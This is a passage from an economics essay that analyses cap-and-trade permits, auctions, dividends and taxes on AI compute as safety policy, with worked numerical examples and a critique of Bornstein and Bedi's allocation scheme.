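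They prefer giving everyone a share of the capital itself that they couldn't sell. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a similar bill, which would give the public half of every AI company with annual sales above $200 million (Fortune, 2026). He estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American $1,000 a year. But the government would own half of each company while also regulating it, and would lose money whenever a safety rule cut the company's profits.

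The comparison between permits and a tax covers only who gets the income. Growiec and colleagues leave market structure out of their framework and don't model a limit on quantity, so they can't say which policy would better hold compute at a safe level. They do see a practical advantage in permits, which are harder to evade than a tax on profits because companies pay for permits before they build but can hide profits or move them abroad.

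That advantage depends on close monitoring, which might eventually have to include ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that Plan A might extend cap-and-trade to consumer chips if their production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level. Manufacturers could also redesign the chips so that nobody could train AI on them.

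### Free permits for running models

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, worry that the cost of compute shuts out universities and small companies, and that AI uses too much electricity. They would limit only inference, the running of finished models for customers, because they fear that a cap on training would damage research. Their scheme would therefore do little to address concerns about what the next model might be able to do.

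Each year a public body would give free permits to companies that use more than a set amount of computation. (Bornstein and Bedi think that selling the permits would drive companies abroad.) A company's allocation is

A = O × B × C.

Here O is the number of operations the company performs, B is a benchmark for energy per operation, and C is an adjustment for the particular company, which can simply be 1. If the company uses E units of energy per operation, its permits cover A/E operations. When C is 1, a company that exactly meets the benchmark can carry on as before, and one that uses a fifth less energy than the benchmark can sell a fifth of its permits.

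This is less of a cap than the name suggests, because O depends on what companies are doing now. If they all doubled their computation, they would get twice as many permits unless the regulator tightened the benchmark. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, but demand for AI could easily grow faster.

Their proof concerns one company choosing how many operations, x, to perform. More computation improves its results, with diminishing returns, and each operation costs a. The company maximises

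−x^(−k) − ax,

where k is a positive number that describes how quickly computation reduces errors. Its best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). Under cap-and-trade, it can also buy or sell permits at a price of b per operation, and its best choice becomes

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

This is smaller whenever b is above zero, so the company uses less computation. The number of free permits doesn't appear in the formula. As with the European power companies, using a free permit costs the company as much as using one it bought.

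With k = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.03, the company cuts its use from 10 units to 5. It comes out ahead if its free permits cover more than about 6.7 units, and Bornstein and Bedi's own simulations likewise show companies gaining when their allocation is large enough. But they take the permit price as given. If every company were like this one and got permits for 7 units, all of them would want to sell and nobody would want to buy, so the price would fall. For the price to stay at 0.03, companies must receive permits for only 5 units each, and then they are all worse off than before the scheme. (The model has no customers, so companies can't recover the loss by charging more.)

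### Whether small companies would gain

Bornstein and Bedi argue that small, efficient companies could support themselves by selling spare permits while they grow. This doesn't follow from their theorems, and the allocation formula gives companies no advantage for being small. Suppose a large company performs 100 units of computation and a small one performs 1, and both use a fifth less energy than the benchmark. The large company can sell permits for 20 units at the benchmark rate, and the small one can sell permits for 0.2. Organizations below the threshold, which would include most universities, get no permits.

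Large companies may also be the efficient ones. Bornstein and Bedi themselves report that Google has cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold. Their best counterexample is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that found cheaper methods while American export controls limited its access to chips. DeepSeek is decent evidence that scarcity encourages efficiency, but it doesn't show that small companies would usually be more efficient than large ones.

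Companies below the threshold could gain in another way, because they wouldn't need permits, while each operation would cost their larger rivals the price of a permit. If the large companies raised their prices, the exempt ones could win customers. But they would have the same advantage if the large companies had bought their permits at auction, so the only added effect of free permits is a gift to the large companies. The regulator could help small companies directly by raising C for them, but then every company would have a reason to lobby over its own C.

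### An auction of ten permits

Selling permits avoids the windfall companies get from free ones, but the highest bidder isn't always the company that can use them most productively. Suppose a government sells ten permits. The leading developer values six of them at $10 billion each and the other four at $4 billion each. New entrants value four permits at $5 billion each. Total value is highest, at $80 billion, when the leader gets six permits and the entrants get four.

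Now suppose the leader gains $3 billion from each permit it denies to the entrants, because it faces less competition. This is a foreclosure value, as in the spectrum auctions. The leader will pay up to $7 billion for each of the last four permits, so it outbids the entrants and takes all ten. The permits are then worth $76 billion in use, $4 billion less than under the best division. Customers also lose the lower prices that competition would have brought.

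Plan A might make foreclosure more tempting, because if developers have to share their research, compute is one of the few advantages a leader can still keep from its rivals.

A rule that no company may hold more than six permits restores the better division. However, the leader then wants six permits and the entrants want four, which matches the ten for sale. Nobody has to outbid anyone, so the government needs a minimum price. If it sells all the permits at a single price, it raises about $50 billion without the holding limit, because the leader has to match the entrants' $5 billion on every permit. With the limit and a minimum price of $4 billion per permit, it raises $40 billion. The limit creates $4 billion of value but costs the treasury about $10 billion, so a finance ministry might well oppose it.

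The auction's format also affects whether foreclosure is profitable. If all permits sell at a single price, outbidding the entrants for the last four also raises the price the leader pays for the first six. If the leader could otherwise have bought those six for less than about $3.7 billion each, foreclosure would cost it more than it would gain.

John Dingell complained that the richest bidders would win spectrum auctions. His complaint is stronger when an entrant has a better use for a permit but can't borrow enough to buy it. Shorter permits would help by reducing the upfront price. In the compute market with a cap of 120 billion hours, the right to supply one chip-hour a year costs $20 if it is permanent and $2 if it lasts one year. An entrant that wants to supply a billion hours a year would need $20 billion for permanent permits, but $2 billion for its first year's permits.

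### Who would lobby for which cap

How permits are allocated also changes which cap people want. The table uses the earlier compute market, where compute costs $2 an hour to supply, and assumes a country of 240 million adults who share any auction revenue equally. The last column shows how much more compute is worth to its users than they pay for it.

| Cap (billion chip-hours) | Profit from free permits ($ billion) | Extra profit from permits bought at auction ($ billion) | Dividend per adult from an auction | Users' benefit ($ billion) |
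|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 (not binding) | 0 | 0 | $0 | 640 |
| 120 | 240 | 0 | $1,000 | 360 |
| 80 | 320 | 0 | $1,333 | 160 |
| 40 | 240 | 0 | $1,000 | 40 |

Companies with free permits want a cap of 80, but suppliers that have to buy permits every year would prefer a looser one. Competition makes these suppliers pay the whole rent to the treasury, so a tighter cap brings them no extra profit. It also leaves them with less to sell, and any that have already paid for chips and buildings may lose money. AI developers that buy compute would also prefer a looser cap. A developer that accounts for a tenth of all use gets a benefit of $36 billion at a cap of 120 but only $16 billion at 80.

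An auction therefore removes the industry's reason to support an excessively tight cap and gives it more reason to oppose a sensible one. The citizens who receive the dividend now have the financial interest in a cap of 80 that the industry had before. If safety requires a cap of 40, each adult has to give up $333 a year.

Some people want much tighter limits than Plan A's. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one contributor to the project preferred "heavy restrictions on compute supply", which might gain 15 to 30 years. A cap that tight could well raise less money than a looser one.

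Citizens also use AI, which affects the cap they prefer. If they received all of the users' benefit as well as the dividend, they would do best with no cap, leaving the danger aside. If they received the dividend and half of the users' benefit, their preferred cap would be about 107. Their preferred cap moves closer to 80 as foreigners buy a larger share of the compute.

Voters might not lobby very hard over $333. But if four companies shared all the free permits equally, each would gain $20 billion a year when the cap moved from 120 to 80, enough to fund extensive lobbying. Plan A's dividend is much larger than $333, though. Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37 in the scenario. The dividend would be most voters' main income, and politicians would find it hard to support a cap that reduced it.

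Plan A aims to give the public a stake in the deal. Mowshowitz says it rejects a complete shutdown on the grounds that an agreement to stop would be unstable and that people would need some continuing progress and a dividend. A dividend from permit sales gives voters a reason to keep a cap, but also a financial interest in the level at which the government sets it.

### Separating the cap from the revenue

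One remedy is to have a safety agency set the cap and the finance ministry run the auction. The agency would publish its evidence and receive none of the money. Legislators could still pressure or overrule it, especially if they had already committed next year's auction revenue. New York City had budgeted for $1.6 billion from taxi medallion sales just as the price began to collapse.

Under Plan A, the cap depends on an international agreement, so the American government couldn't change it alone to balance its budget. That protection would be weaker if the American and Chinese governments could both earn more from the same change.

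A fixed dividend would reduce the pressure from voters. If the government paid every adult $1,000 whatever the auction raised, the revenue would cover the cost under a cap of 40, 80 or 120, and voters would have no financial reason to prefer one of them. A cap of 20 would raise only $583 per adult, so the government would need savings to keep paying. Growiec and colleagues point out that a fixed payment soon becomes trivial in a fast-growing economy. Tying it to national income would solve that problem but would give voters a reason to want faster growth and perhaps a looser cap.

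Alaska has partly solved this problem for its oil money by saving some of the revenue in a fund. Since 1982 it has paid residents a dividend from the fund's investment earnings, so this year's payment doesn't depend on this year's drilling. Politicians still fight over the payment. Governor Bill Walker cut it by about half in 2016, and Mike Dunleavy won the governorship two years later after promising to restore it. A compute fund would probably cause similar fights, but they would be over how much of the savings to spend rather than how much compute to allow. At a 5 per cent return, the government would also have to save all the revenue from a cap of 120 for about 14 years before the earnings could pay each adult $1,000.

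Short-term permits can reduce the pressure to keep the cap low from companies that have already bought permits at auction. At a cap of 80 billion permits, each permit earns $4 a year, so a permanent one sells for $40 to an investor who wants a 10 per cent return. If new evidence showed that a cap of 120 billion was safe, raising it would cut each permit's earnings to $2 a year and its value to $20. The holders of the original 80 billion permits would lose $1.6 trillion and would fight the change as taxi owners did. If permits lasted only one year, the government could wait for them to expire and sell more the next year.

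One-year permits, like short AI licences, would discourage long-term investment. As a compromise, the government could sell five-year permits and have a fifth of them expire each year. It could then cut the cap by up to a fifth a year without cancelling anyone's permit, although that would be too slow in an emergency.

### Hoarding

Companies may leave permits unused to save them for later or to keep them from rivals. Bornstein and Bedi would let companies bank unused permits, as pollution markets often do. Banking does little harm with carbon dioxide, because the climate responds mainly to total emissions over many years, but the danger from AI may depend more on how much compute someone uses at once. If companies used 100 billion of their 120 billion permitted hours a year for three years and saved the rest, they could use 180 billion in the fourth. A cap meant for safety should therefore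 make unused permits expire or strictly limit how many a company can save.

An auction makes it expensive to hoard permits to block a rival. In the ten-permit auction, an idle permit would cost the leader about $5 billion and gain it only $3 billion. The leader buys the last four permits because it can also use them. If it expected to gain more than $5 billion from each permit it denied to the entrants, it might buy permits and leave them idle.

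Unused permits reduce competition, but they don't make AI more dangerous if they expire soon, because total compute use stays below the cap. Cancelling a company's future permits if it doesn't use its current ones could do more harm, since the company might run pointless computations to keep its share. Safer ways to help entrants would be to hold frequent auctions and limit how many permits a company and its affiliates can hold in total.

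### Countries that don't share the proceeds

A cap would raise prices for customers around the world, but the governments that sold the permits would get the extra money. If foreigners bought half of the compute in the example, they would pay $120 billion a year towards the American dividend.

Benzinga reports that under Plan A the American government would pay an average of $1,200 a year to about 4 billion adults outside the United States and China, which would have its own AI boom. American adults would receive about 38 times as much in 2032. By 2035 the foreign payment would reach $10,000, but Americans would receive 100 times as much. Even $1,200 would be a large sum in the poorest countries, but the people receiving it couldn't vote against an American politician who wanted to cut it.

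Other countries could raise some money with a token tax. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) recommends charging the tax at the point of sale, so that a country collects money where people use AI even if it has no data centres. In a small country, customers would probably bear the tax, because suppliers could sell their limited compute elsewhere. A large group of countries acting together might recover some of the rent by forcing suppliers to accept a lower price.

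Growiec and colleagues think token taxes would become less useful over time, because in their framework AI software becomes abundant and income shifts to the owners of the machines that run it. But the price of a token also includes the cost of those machines, so a tax on the full price might remain useful for longer than they expect.

### A compute tax instead

A government could avoid many of these problems by taxing compute. In the example, a tax of $2 an hour raises the same $240 billion as an auction with a cap of 120 billion hours, and companies have no permits to hoard or defend. But the treasury would still depend on the revenue, which would still be highest at 80 billion hours.

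A tax is also easy to cut, because a legislature can lower it in any annual budget. Abolishing the $2 tax would save users $280 billion a year. Citizens who received a dividend from the tax would object, but nobody would own an asset that lost its value. A company that had just paid $20 for a permanent permit, however, would fight any plan to issue more. This resistance would help preserve a cap that was still needed, but it would also make the cap harder to loosen if the danger turned out to be smaller than people thought.

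One-year permits would lose most of that resistance. Politically, they would resemble a tax whose rate bidders set each year, except that compute use couldn't exceed the cap when demand grew.
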